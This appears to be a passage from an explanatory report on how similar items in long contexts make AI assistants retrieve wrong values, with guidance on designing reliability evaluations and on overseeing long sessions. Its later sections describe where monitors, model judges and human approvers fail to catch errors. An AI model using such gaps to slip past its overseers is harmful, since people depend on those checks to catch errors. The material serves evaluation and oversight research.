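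| The assistant gives the value of a similar item | Add a distinctive detail to the question, or select the item by its exact number | The software or user has to know the detail | The right item is missing from the selected text |
| The assistant repeats its own wrong or premature answer | Replace its earlier replies with a placeholder | Drafts and code disappear | The assistant starts earlier work again |
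| Accuracy falls as unrelated text accumulates | Remove that text, or search first | The search can miss evidence | Questions that need several passages get worse |
| The assistant invents or miscopies a value | Use a model that copies its evidence exactly | It requires special training and software | The model quotes nothing, or quotes the wrong item |
| Old updates compete, but the software can't remove them | Insert a simulated exchange that closes the old batch | Everything before it becomes harder to use | Errors concern values that last changed before the exchange |

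## Designing a reliability evaluation

Any of these remedies can fail, so the clerk's employer needs to know how often the assistant gives the right total in ordinary sessions, before and after a change. Many published tests can't measure this, because they put each question in a new session or hide one fact in a long, unrelated text.

### Why a clean test can overstate reliability

A test run in a new session contains no outdated totals or earlier replies that the assistant could confuse with the correct answer. In a test that hides a fact in unrelated text, the fact may be hard to find, but nothing else in the text resembles it. A high score on either test therefore applies mainly to queries where the context contains no items similar to the correct one.

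Even unrelated conversation can lower a score. Hankache and colleagues also put 64,000 tokens of real chats between people and chatbots before the science questions and repeated the instructions just before each question. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 52.4 to 45.8 per cent and Gemini Pro's from 54.5 to 48.1, while Claude Haiku's barely changed. The models had nothing to retrieve from the chats, so this test probably leaves out most of the interference that the clerk's assistant faces.

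The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from nine countries and the European Union, that tests reflect the conditions of use as far as is practical. In early 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that it was seeking comments on its own draft practices. Princeton University researchers urged the agency in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) to treat reliability as a separate goal from capability. They had tested 14 models and found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while reliability improved only slightly. They added that 90 per cent accuracy may be enough when a person checks the work but too low when nobody does.

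### Counting rivals in real sessions

The evaluation starts with a random sample of real sessions and the exact input the assistant received for each answer. For each query, a reviewer writes down the key, the correct value and every statement in the input that gives the key a different value. The number of these statements is the rival count.

Suppose a clerk asks an assistant for the total of invoice 1057 before and after the supplier corrects it. Before the correction, no other statement competes with the right answer. Afterwards two do, because the invoice and the assistant's first reply both give the old total of $2,315. The reviewer should record the number of different competing values as well as the number of statements, since repeating an old value can make the assistant more likely to give it.

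The reviewer should also note the input's length, the number of near matches such as invoice 1047, and whether they come before or after the target. A second person should independently count the near matches for some of the same queries. If the two counts differ, the counting rules need to be clearer. A language model can count the rest once its counts agree well enough with theirs.

### Building the test items

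The next step is to build a grid of rival counts and context lengths that covers the range found in the logs. For the clerk's employer, it might combine 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 rivals with 8,000, 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. Each conversation has the same number of other invoices, and each rival replaces neutral filler of the same length.

The conversations with no rivals are the neutral-filler control. Liu recommends a visible control of this kind for any claim about length. Each conversation must also include enough information to identify the right total, such as a statement that the latest correction applies.

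This grid has 15 combinations. With 100 conversations for each, the assistant has to read 84 million tokens. A tester can leave out combinations that never occur in the logs, but should keep the ones without rivals. A small trial run will catch mistakes before the tester pays for the full one.

The test should also vary whether the target comes before or after the similar items. Questions about current totals test only proactive interference, so the test should include questions about original totals if users ask for them. The amount of text after the target should vary as well, so that the right answer isn't always in the last few messages.

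The test should use the same model version, instructions, tools, reasoning effort and output limit as the deployed assistant. The International Network warns that two providers may offer the same model with different context lengths or numerical precision, so the tester should also record the provider. It also advises evaluators to adjust prompts and settings on one set of items and report results on another. Remedies should likewise be chosen on one set of conversations and tested on another, because the best of ten remedies on a single set may have come out ahead partly by chance.

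### Scoring the errors and reporting a curve

The tester should count old values of the right key, values of other keys, invented values and missing answers separately. A remedy that removes old values from the context should reduce how often the assistant returns them. If only missing answers become rarer, something else has improved. The tester should also record whether the assistant expressed doubt. Chattaraj and Raj report that more than 97 per cent of wrong retrievals in their tests came with no sign of uncertainty, so a user would have had no reason to check them.

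The main result should be a plot of accuracy against the number of rivals, with one line for each length. A summary such as the endurance score doesn't show whether accuracy drops at the first rival or the tenth, which a developer needs to know to choose a remedy.

Some evaluations already report results by number of competitors, including OpenAI's MRCR and those by Liu, by Ghaffari and colleagues, and by Chattaraj and Raj. All four use artificial material, and none estimates how often users encounter each number of competitors.

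### From the curve to accuracy in use

To estimate accuracy in use, the tester multiplies the accuracy at each rival count by the share of real queries with that count, then adds the results. The figures in this table are illustrative and don't describe any particular model.

| Rivals | Share of queries | Accuracy | Right answers per 1,000 queries | Wrong answers per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
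| None | 70% | 98% | 686 | 14 |
| One | 20% | 60% | 120 | 80 |
| Five or more | 10% | 20% | 20 | 80 |
| All queries | 100% | 82.6% | 826 | 174 |

This assistant would score 98 per cent on a test without similar items competing with the correct one, but its accuracy in use is 82.6 per cent. In a session with twenty such queries, the clerk should expect about 3.5 wrong answers, rather than the 0.4 implied by the test score.

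Queries with rivals make up 30 per cent of the total and account for 92 per cent of the errors. Eliminating every error on queries without rivals would therefore raise accuracy in use by only 1.4 points. Raising accuracy on queries with one rival from 60 to 90 per cent would add six points.

The result also depends on how many rivals each query has. In an office where 40 per cent of queries have no rival, 30 per cent have one and 30 per cent have five or more, the same assistant would be right only 63 per cent of the time. The employer should therefore count rivals again when the work changes.

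The table can also help to divide up the tests. For the most precise estimate of accuracy in use, the number of tests at each rival count should be proportional to w√(p(1 − p)), where w is the share of queries and p is the accuracy. Out of 1,000 independent tests, about 415 should have no rival, 415 should have one and 170 should have five or more. Queries with one rival are much less common than those with none, but they need as many tests because their outcomes vary more.

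### Why 460 answers can be worth only 20

The calculation above assumes independent tests, but answers from the same stream of updates aren't independent. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, gives the standard correction, called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of answers per stream, and ρ is the correlation between answers from the same stream. A correlation of 0 means the answers are unrelated, and 1 means they all succeed or fail together.

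Suppose a tester asks about 46 keys in each of ten streams, which gives 460 answers, and suppose the correlation between answers from the same stream is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 45 × 0.5 = 23.5, so the 460 answers carry as much information as 460 ÷ 23.5, or about 20, independent ones. At 50 per cent accuracy, the usual 95 per cent margin of error would be 4.6 percentage points if the answers were independent, but correcting for the correlation widens it to 22 points.

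Doubling the number of streams doubles the information, but adding more questions to each stream adds little. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) points out that a group of answers can never give more information than 1/ρ independent answers, where ρ is the correlation between answers in the group. If the answers within a stream have a correlation of 0.5, that limit is two. Five questions per stream already give the equivalent of 1.67 independent answers, and 46 give 1.96.

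In the same study, models rated each item ten times. The correlations between ratings ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so the ten ratings carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Repeated ratings of one item probably agree more than answers about different keys, so a tester should estimate the correlation from a pilot run of the test itself.

The problem also affects DROP, a well-known reading test with several questions about each passage. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports a standard error of 0.44 points when the questions are treated as independent and 1.34 after correcting for the shared passages. Miller recommends reporting the number of groups of related questions next to the number of questions. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, applies such corrections to the output of common testing tools.

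Ten streams may be too few even for the corrected formula. *GYROval* cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum and reports that with 11 to 20 groups, a test designed for a 5 per cent false-positive rate has a rate of 8 to 12 per cent. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated small tests and also found the corrected intervals too narrow. They recommend a Bayesian method that estimates the variation between groups along with the overall accuracy.

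For independent answers, Bowyer and colleagues suggest the Wilson interval, which is available in standard software. The choice of interval matters most for perfect scores, which are likely in conversations without rival items. If the assistant answers 20 of 20 questions correctly, the usual formula gives a margin of error of zero, while the Wilson interval runs from 84 to 100 per cent. With 200 correct answers out of 200, the lower end of the Wilson interval is still only about 98 per cent.

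### When runs are nearly all right or nearly all wrong

An average score can be far from the result of any actual session when each run is either almost entirely right or almost entirely wrong, as in the longest streams that Chattaraj and Raj tested.

Suppose one assistant gets 45 per cent of answers right in every session, while another gets 90 per cent right in half its sessions and none in the rest. Both average 45 per cent, but they need different remedies. The first is unreliable throughout, whereas the second would be fairly useful if the developer could find out what goes wrong in the bad sessions. The second assistant's answers have a within-session correlation of 0.82, so 460 answers from ten sessions would provide only about as much information as 12 independent answers.

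The report should show the score of every run, or at least the share of runs near the top and near the bottom. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses a related method that first records whether each run succeeded and then analyses the scores of the successful runs.

Such results also make it risky to stop as soon as the scores look stable. If one run in five reaches 90 per cent accuracy and the others fail completely, there is a 26 per cent chance that the first six runs will all fail. The interval would then look narrow, and the tester might stop and report an accuracy of zero instead of the true average of 18 per cent. It is safer to fix the number of runs in advance.

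### More conversations or more repeats?

A tester with a fixed budget can write new conversations or run the same ones several times. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends using more items with fewer repeats to get a precise average. In an example by Miller, where question difficulty is evenly spread, asking each question twice reduces the variance of the average by a third, while doubling the number of questions halves it.

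Repeats also help to establish whether an assistant fails on the same queries each time, which is why the Princeton researchers run every task five times. A developer can find and fix a weakness more easily when the same queries always fail than when the failures change from run to run. In NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from February 2026, models averaged about 83 per cent on two sets of questions, one about tables of data and one about logical arguments, but their results on each logic question varied more between attempts.

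A practical compromise is to run every conversation once and a random subset five times. Repeated runs are needed even when the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, is set to zero. The International Network notes that answers can still vary, for example because of how the provider groups requests. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, since this changes the model's behaviour.

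Pairing makes comparisons more precise without extra testing. The tester uses the same target and question with and without rivals, then compares the results item by item. If the two sets of scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference, according to Miller's formula. Miller's worked example incorrectly gives the reduction as a third. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), pairing can allow testers to detect differences several times smaller.

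### Objections to testing with rivals

Competing items invented for a test may cause more errors than real ones. Liu's prompts gave no rule for choosing between competing codes, while a real correction usually includes a date or identifies what it replaces. In Murshed's test, dates removed most of the harm.

Distractors that compete less directly with the target also do less harm. When Ghaffari and colleagues compared kinds of distractor, the only statistically significant effect was Claude's 11-point loss among records in the same format. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that loss ran from 3 to 22 points, so even this effect could be small.

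*GraphNIAH* (2026), a test of reasoning about networks of linked items, found no clear effect of distractor type in newer models. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 41 and 50 per cent across five types of distractor. Gemini 3.8 Flash ranged from 72 per cent with code to 88 per cent with essays, but no two types differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. However, filler such as code, essays and Wikipedia text doesn't normally offer a second answer to the question, so the result is weak evidence about interference between similar items.

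Real rivals can also be harder than artificial ones, for example when a user never says that an old fact has changed. To check, a tester can replay real sessions from the logs with their rivals in place, then replay them with the rivals replaced by other real text of the same length, much as Repantis and colleagues did with search results. If the assistant does better in the sessions with real rivals than the curve predicts for the same rival counts and lengths, the artificial rivals are too hard.

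A fresh-session score is still useful because it measures what the model can do when nothing competes with the answer. If the assistant misreads an invoice in a new session, removing old totals from a longer session won't fix the error. A fresh session is also the right test for software that opens a new context for every request.

Model rankings from new sessions are not always a dependable guide to which model to use in long sessions. Hankache and colleagues tested six models and found the same ranking after 64,000 tokens of unrelated chat as in new sessions. The ranking changed after equally long histories of questions on other subjects, with instructions only at the start. Claude Haiku rose from last place to third, and Gemini Flash fell from third to last.

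### A checklist for long-context claims

A test's design can determine its conclusion. Arjmandi also shortened inputs in GraphWalks, a test in which models follow links through a long list of connections. Cutting out the middle of the input lowered the scores of all four models by 35 to 43 points, while removing only unneeded connections had no statistically significant effect.

These questions can help a reader judge someone else's claim about a model's performance in long contexts.

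| Question | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Was the right answer in the context every time? | If not, some errors come from missing text |
| How many rivals did each question have? | A score without rivals says little about data that change |
| Did the text make clear which value was right? | If not, the model may have had to guess |
| Is there a comparison with neutral text of the same length? | Without one, length and competition are hard to separate |
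| Did the order and position vary? | The result may hold only for answers near the end |
| Does the report classify the wrong answers? | Old values, missing answers and invented ones need different remedies |
| How many separate contexts did the test use? | Hundreds of answers from ten contexts may be worth only twenty |
| Do the error bars allow for answers that share a context? | If not, they are probably too narrow |
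| Does the report show individual runs? | An average can hide runs that failed completely |
| Could the test have detected a difference that matters? | "Not significant" may only mean that the sample was small |
| Did the model settings match those in use? | More reasoning or a different provider can change the score |
| Do real users meet the same mix of rivals and lengths? | If not, the score needs new weights before it can predict accuracy in use |

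## Overseeing a long session

An evaluation estimates how often an assistant will fail, but someone still has to decide whether to trust a particular answer. Interference makes this hard because the wrong answer is usually a real value from the same session. Suppose the assistant gives $1,840 as the amount for invoice 1057, when that figure belongs to another invoice. It has the right format and a plausible size, and a clerk who searches the conversation for it will find it. The clerk can catch the mistake only by checking invoice 1057 itself.

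### Errors without any sign of doubt

The assistant's wording rarely reveals the mistake. In tests by Chattaraj and Raj, more than 97 per cent of wrong retrievals carried no sign of uncertainty, but this figure includes missing answers, which a user would notice anyway. The only signs of doubt they describe are explicit refusals, all in response to questions about last values. These refusals make up about 2.3 per cent of all the errors they classified, so they could account for every error that showed uncertainty. In that case, none of the intrusions came with a warning.

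The task required only a long list of values, so the models had little opportunity to express doubt. An assistant that explains its answers might express doubt more often.

### Signals that stay normal while accuracy falls

Monitoring software usually doesn't have the right answer, so it has to rely on other properties of the replies. Şenol tested this approach on the 100-turn dialogues where accuracy collapsed with the full history in context. For GPT-4o-mini, he collected three replies from the same context at every turn and calculated three scores that don't require the right answer.

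| Score | What it measures | Turns 1–5 | Turns 81–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of right answers | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Consistency | Agreement between the repeated answers | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Coherence | Absence of contradictions between neighbouring steps of the reasoning | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Stability | Similarity of the repeated replies as texts | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Asking the same question again in the same session is a weak check, because an assistant that has settled on a wrong total can reason from it without contradicting itself and repeat it in nearly the same words. Between turns 6 and 15, consistency rose while accuracy halved.

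Şenol then fed such scores to five standard detectors, programs that track a number over time and raise an alarm when it leaves its normal range. He set their thresholds so that at most 5 per cent of dialogues with constant difficulty should trigger an alarm. A signal counted as an early warning only if, across models, it triggered an alarm before accuracy did and stayed within the false-alarm limit. No signal met these conditions.

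Coherence showed early promise as a warning sign, but it also produced false alarms. In dialogues with a verified state summary, where only planned changes in difficulty lowered accuracy, a rule based on coherence raised an alarm in 11 of the 18 dialogues with a change for one model and 16 of 18 for another. It also raised an alarm in 6 and 3 of the 12 dialogues without a change, respectively.

The main monitor also had a design flaw. It couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40, but the first planned change came at turn 34. After Şenol removed this delay, coherence triggered an alarm in only 5 to 8 of each model's 18 changed dialogues. The coherence alarm came before the accuracy alarm in 4 of the 14 dialogues that had both.

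### How large a drop one session can reveal

Even a monitor that knew which answers were right would struggle with a single session. If an assistant is right 80 per cent of the time, its score over 20 answers has a standard deviation of about nine percentage points from chance alone. Şenol calculates the smallest drop in accuracy that a monitor can reliably detect as:

smallest drop = (1.645σ₀ + 0.842σ₁) ÷ √n

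Here n is the number of answers in the window, and σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of a single answer's score before and after the drop. Each equals √(p(1 − p)), where p is the accuracy at that point. The factor 1.645 limits false alarms to 5 per cent, and 0.842 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the drop. The table starts from 80 per cent accuracy and uses a window of 20 turns.

| Dialogues pooled | Answers in the window | Smallest drop, one check | Smallest drop, 67 checks |
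|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| 6 | 120 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 18 | 360 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

With one dialogue, accuracy has to fall from 80 to 56 per cent before a single check is likely to detect the drop. A monitor that checks at every turn from 34 to 100 has 67 chances to raise a false alarm, so it needs a stricter threshold. In simulations, accuracy had to fall by about 50 percentage points with one dialogue, 20 with six and 10 with eighteen before Şenol's actual detectors caught the drop.

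The detectors missed the collapse itself because accuracy began falling at turn 1, before they had a normal period to compare with. A monitor that treated GPT-4o-mini's first 20 turns as normal would use their average accuracy of about 34 per cent as its baseline, instead of the initial 61 per cent. The bound doesn't explain this failure, since a fall of about 50 points is large enough to show up in one dialogue.

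Performance also collapsed in the dialogues with constant difficulty, which were meant to give the detectors a baseline. When the detectors tracked accuracy, most settings had no threshold that kept false alarms within 5 per cent. A baseline should therefore come from outside the long session, for example from the same questions asked in fresh contexts.

### People who approve similar requests

Suppose the assistant also prepares a payment for each invoice and the clerk approves the payments one by one. Human experiments on runs of similar items suggest that interference could build up within a few requests. The clerk has already seen $1,840 and might accept it under invoice 1057 because it looks familiar.

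Interference should matter most when the clerk approves from memory. If the invoice appears next to the payment, the clerk only has to compare two figures. But according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial agents show a raw command on a single line. Twenty such lines may differ in only a few digits.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on repeated approvals. The study covers 11,429 reviews of AI agents' code by 400 people over seven months. The approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8 per cent in the second half. When the reviews were pooled, it rose from 27.9 per cent in the first tenth to 42.4 per cent in the last, while comments on individual lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of code written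 by people declined over the same period, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general.

Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload explains this best, because approvals rose as comments fell. But better code would produce the same pattern, since it gives reviewers less to comment on, and all four main agents received updates during the year. The study didn't measure code quality, so it can't show which approvals were wrong.

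The study can't show interference, because it didn't vary how similar the requests were. Habituation means people respond less to a prompt they have seen often, and fatigue means they put in less effort as they do more work. Interference would make a reviewer confuse one request with another, even when rested and attentive.

Other evidence also points to causes besides interference. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched on automatic approval, so there was no decision for interference to affect. Of the 16 participants in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three read them carefully. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds delivery pressure as a possible reason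 for repeated approval.

A better display may not be enough to make oversight reliable. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants missed small but important errors in a detailed list of an agent's steps. A new display that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and feel more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

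### Models that review long transcripts

A second model could review the session instead of a person, but it would have to read the same twenty invoices and could also confuse similar items.

Models do badly at reviewing long records. *TRAIL* (2025) tested eight models on 148 agent records containing 841 errors. On the two sets of records, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 18 per cent and 5 per cent for identifying both the location and type of errors. Three models couldn't fit the full records into their context windows.

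Newer models still miss most first mistakes in long runs. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, the best of six judges, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, found the first mistake in 26.8 per cent of programming runs and 32.3 per cent of computer-use runs. A 4-billion-parameter model did better after training on labelled mistakes, so size isn't the main obstacle. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) reports that accuracy in finding the first error was 11 to 22 points lower on the longest quarter of runs, and that models overlooked small factual errors in long texts.

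These results fit interference, but longer records also contain more steps to choose from and more places where an error could be missed. The reviewers' wrong answers are more informative. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gave three current models 184 records of failed runs. When the models read a whole record at once, they named the exact step that caused the failure in only 15 to 18 per cent of cases, but came within one step of it in about 46 per cent. They may have confused neighbouring steps, or found the right step and miscounted. Asking them to quote the faulty step would help to distinguish these explanations.

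Deng and colleagues got better results by splitting each record into parts and tracing how later steps used earlier results. With GLM-5.2, this method found the exact step in 52.7 per cent of cases, compared with 44.6 per cent without the splitting. Each part came with summaries of the others, so splitting reduced both the amount of text shown in full and the number of similar steps in it. On records of 33 to 130 steps, the method succeeded in only 17.2 per cent of cases.

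High scores on such tests can also be misleading. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in one part of a test with planted errors, picking the last step that contained any reasoning located the error 99.7 per cent of the time. A judge could therefore score well on that part without comparing steps.

The clearest evidence that neighbouring items affect a model's judgement comes from shorter material. In *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), five models with 4 to 9 billion parameters graded 2,000 student answers and 2,000 social-media comments in batches of 25. Putting the same items into different random batches changed 11 to 22 per cent of the decisions, whereas renaming the items or rewording the instruction changed at most 8.4 per cent. Four models with 14 to 32 billion parameters changed 6 to 15 per cent of their decisions between batches.

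To find the cause, Xie and Alanwar edited the context just before the model wrote a verdict. Replacing the model's earlier verdicts with those from another batch changed 7 to 23 per cent of decisions, and replacing the neighbouring texts changed 9 to 26 per cent. Overall agreement with human labels hardly changed, so an accuracy check would have missed the problem. The experiment isn't a direct test of interference, because it didn't compare similar neighbours with dissimilar ones and the models judged items instead of retrieving values.

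Earlier verdicts can also push a model in the opposite direction from the human reviewers. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the same 30 research proposals in 200 random orders. It accepted 73.0 per cent of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6 per cent of those that followed an acceptance. Up to 3.4 points of this gap could arise because each order uses every proposal once, so an acceptance leaves fewer acceptable proposals for later. The rest suggests that the previous verdict affected the next one.

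A reviewer model can do much better with a narrow task. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) planted faults in the records of a simulated support desk. A 14-billion-parameter reviewer that saw only the request and the final reply flagged 34 to 76 per cent of the faults that left the reply unchanged, but it flagged the matching faultless runs just as often. When told to check each step, it flagged all of these faults and none of 100 faultless runs. The simulation followed fixed rules, which made its records easier to check than those of most offices.

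### A review procedure

In the procedure below, the reviewer compares specific values instead of judging whether a whole transcript looks right. None of the studies named here tested all five steps together.

| Step | Reason | Tested? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a ledger of current values outside the conversation | Replaced values can't compete with the current ones | Yes, with an exact ledger that a program maintained |
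| Ask critical questions again in a fresh context | The similar items that may have caused the error are absent | Not as a way to catch errors |
| Compare sources before each irreversible action | A wrong value may look plausible until someone compares it | Yes, in simulated tasks |
| Pool results from many sessions | One session is too short to reveal a moderate decline | Partly |
| Break up runs of similar approvals | A change of material reduces interference in people | Not for approvals |

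The ledger should take its values from the invoices and corrections, not from the assistant's replies, which may already be wrong. A ledger of this kind, the verified state summary, kept accuracy high in Şenol's long dialogues.

For the second step, the fresh context should contain only invoice 1057, any corrections to it and the question. Suppose the assistant gets 100 of 1,000 totals wrong in long sessions, and a fresh context gets 1 per cent wrong, independently of the first error. Comparing the two answers would flag about 99 of the 100 errors and nine correct totals, leaving the clerk 108 totals to check instead of 1,000. If the invoice itself is hard to read, both answers may be wrong in the same way.

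Şenol recommends comparing answers like this but tested only whether the model was ready to answer with and without its earlier replies. That measure recorded failures only after they had begun. Voting over several crowded contexts isn't a good substitute, because it doesn't remove the influence of other items. In the study by Xie and Alanwar, the majority verdict from fifteen random batches differed from the verdict on the item alone in 8 to 18 per cent of cases. This doesn't show that the single verdicts are more accurate.

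Before an irreversible action such as a payment, a person or an automated check has to compare the amount with its source. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) tested model reviewers on sessions where an assistant might have given a customer another customer's data. The reviewers did no better than chance, because the wrong value was as plausible as the right one. Showing them the true value raised their accuracy to only 68 per cent, but also explicitly telling them to compare the two values raised it to 100 per cent. When they instead compared the answer with one from a second run, they reached 90 per cent, but two of the seven models got much worse as sessions grew longer.

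Ordinary software is safer than a model for checking exact values. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a program that read the application's state agreed with human reviewers on 113 of 120 tasks, compared with 95 for a model judge. In *ARE* (2025), a verifier with exact checks agreed with human labels on 98 per cent of 450 runs, while a model judge agreed on 72 per cent and accepted runs too readily. *Gaia2* (2026) uses the same verifier, which requires identifiers to match exactly and has a model check only text whose wording can vary. In the clerk's case, a program should therefore compare the invoice number and amount, and a model or person can check the payment message.

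Pooling dialogues worked in a small test. With six combined, a detector that tracked accuracy found all three kinds of planned change in both models. But Şenol measured false alarms on only two unchanged groups per model, and one of the four groups triggered an alarm. The method also needs correct answers for comparison, so an employer would have to check a random sample from each stage of many sessions. Keeping the results for early and late turns separate would prevent good early answers from hiding a later decline.

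Yu and colleagues suggest breaking up similar approvals by rotating reviewers and having someone else inspect long runs of approvals. An employer could also alternate invoices with other work, as long as the clerk finishes each invoice before switching. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that researchers have rarely tested whether findings about reviewing suggestions also apply to autonomous actions, so an employer should measure the effect of any of these changes.

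*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends limiting each reviewer's workload and planting errors to see whether reviewers catch them. Planted errors could also help distinguish interference from fatigue. Some planted payments would use an amount the clerk has already approved for another invoice, and others would use an equally plausible amount the clerk has never seen. Fatigue should make the clerk miss more of both as the run continues. Interference, if present, should make the clerk miss familiar amounts more often than new ones. The clerk should also catch more of the familiar amounts after a stretch of different work than after an equally long run of invoices. The payment system would have to block every planted payment, even if the clerk approves it.
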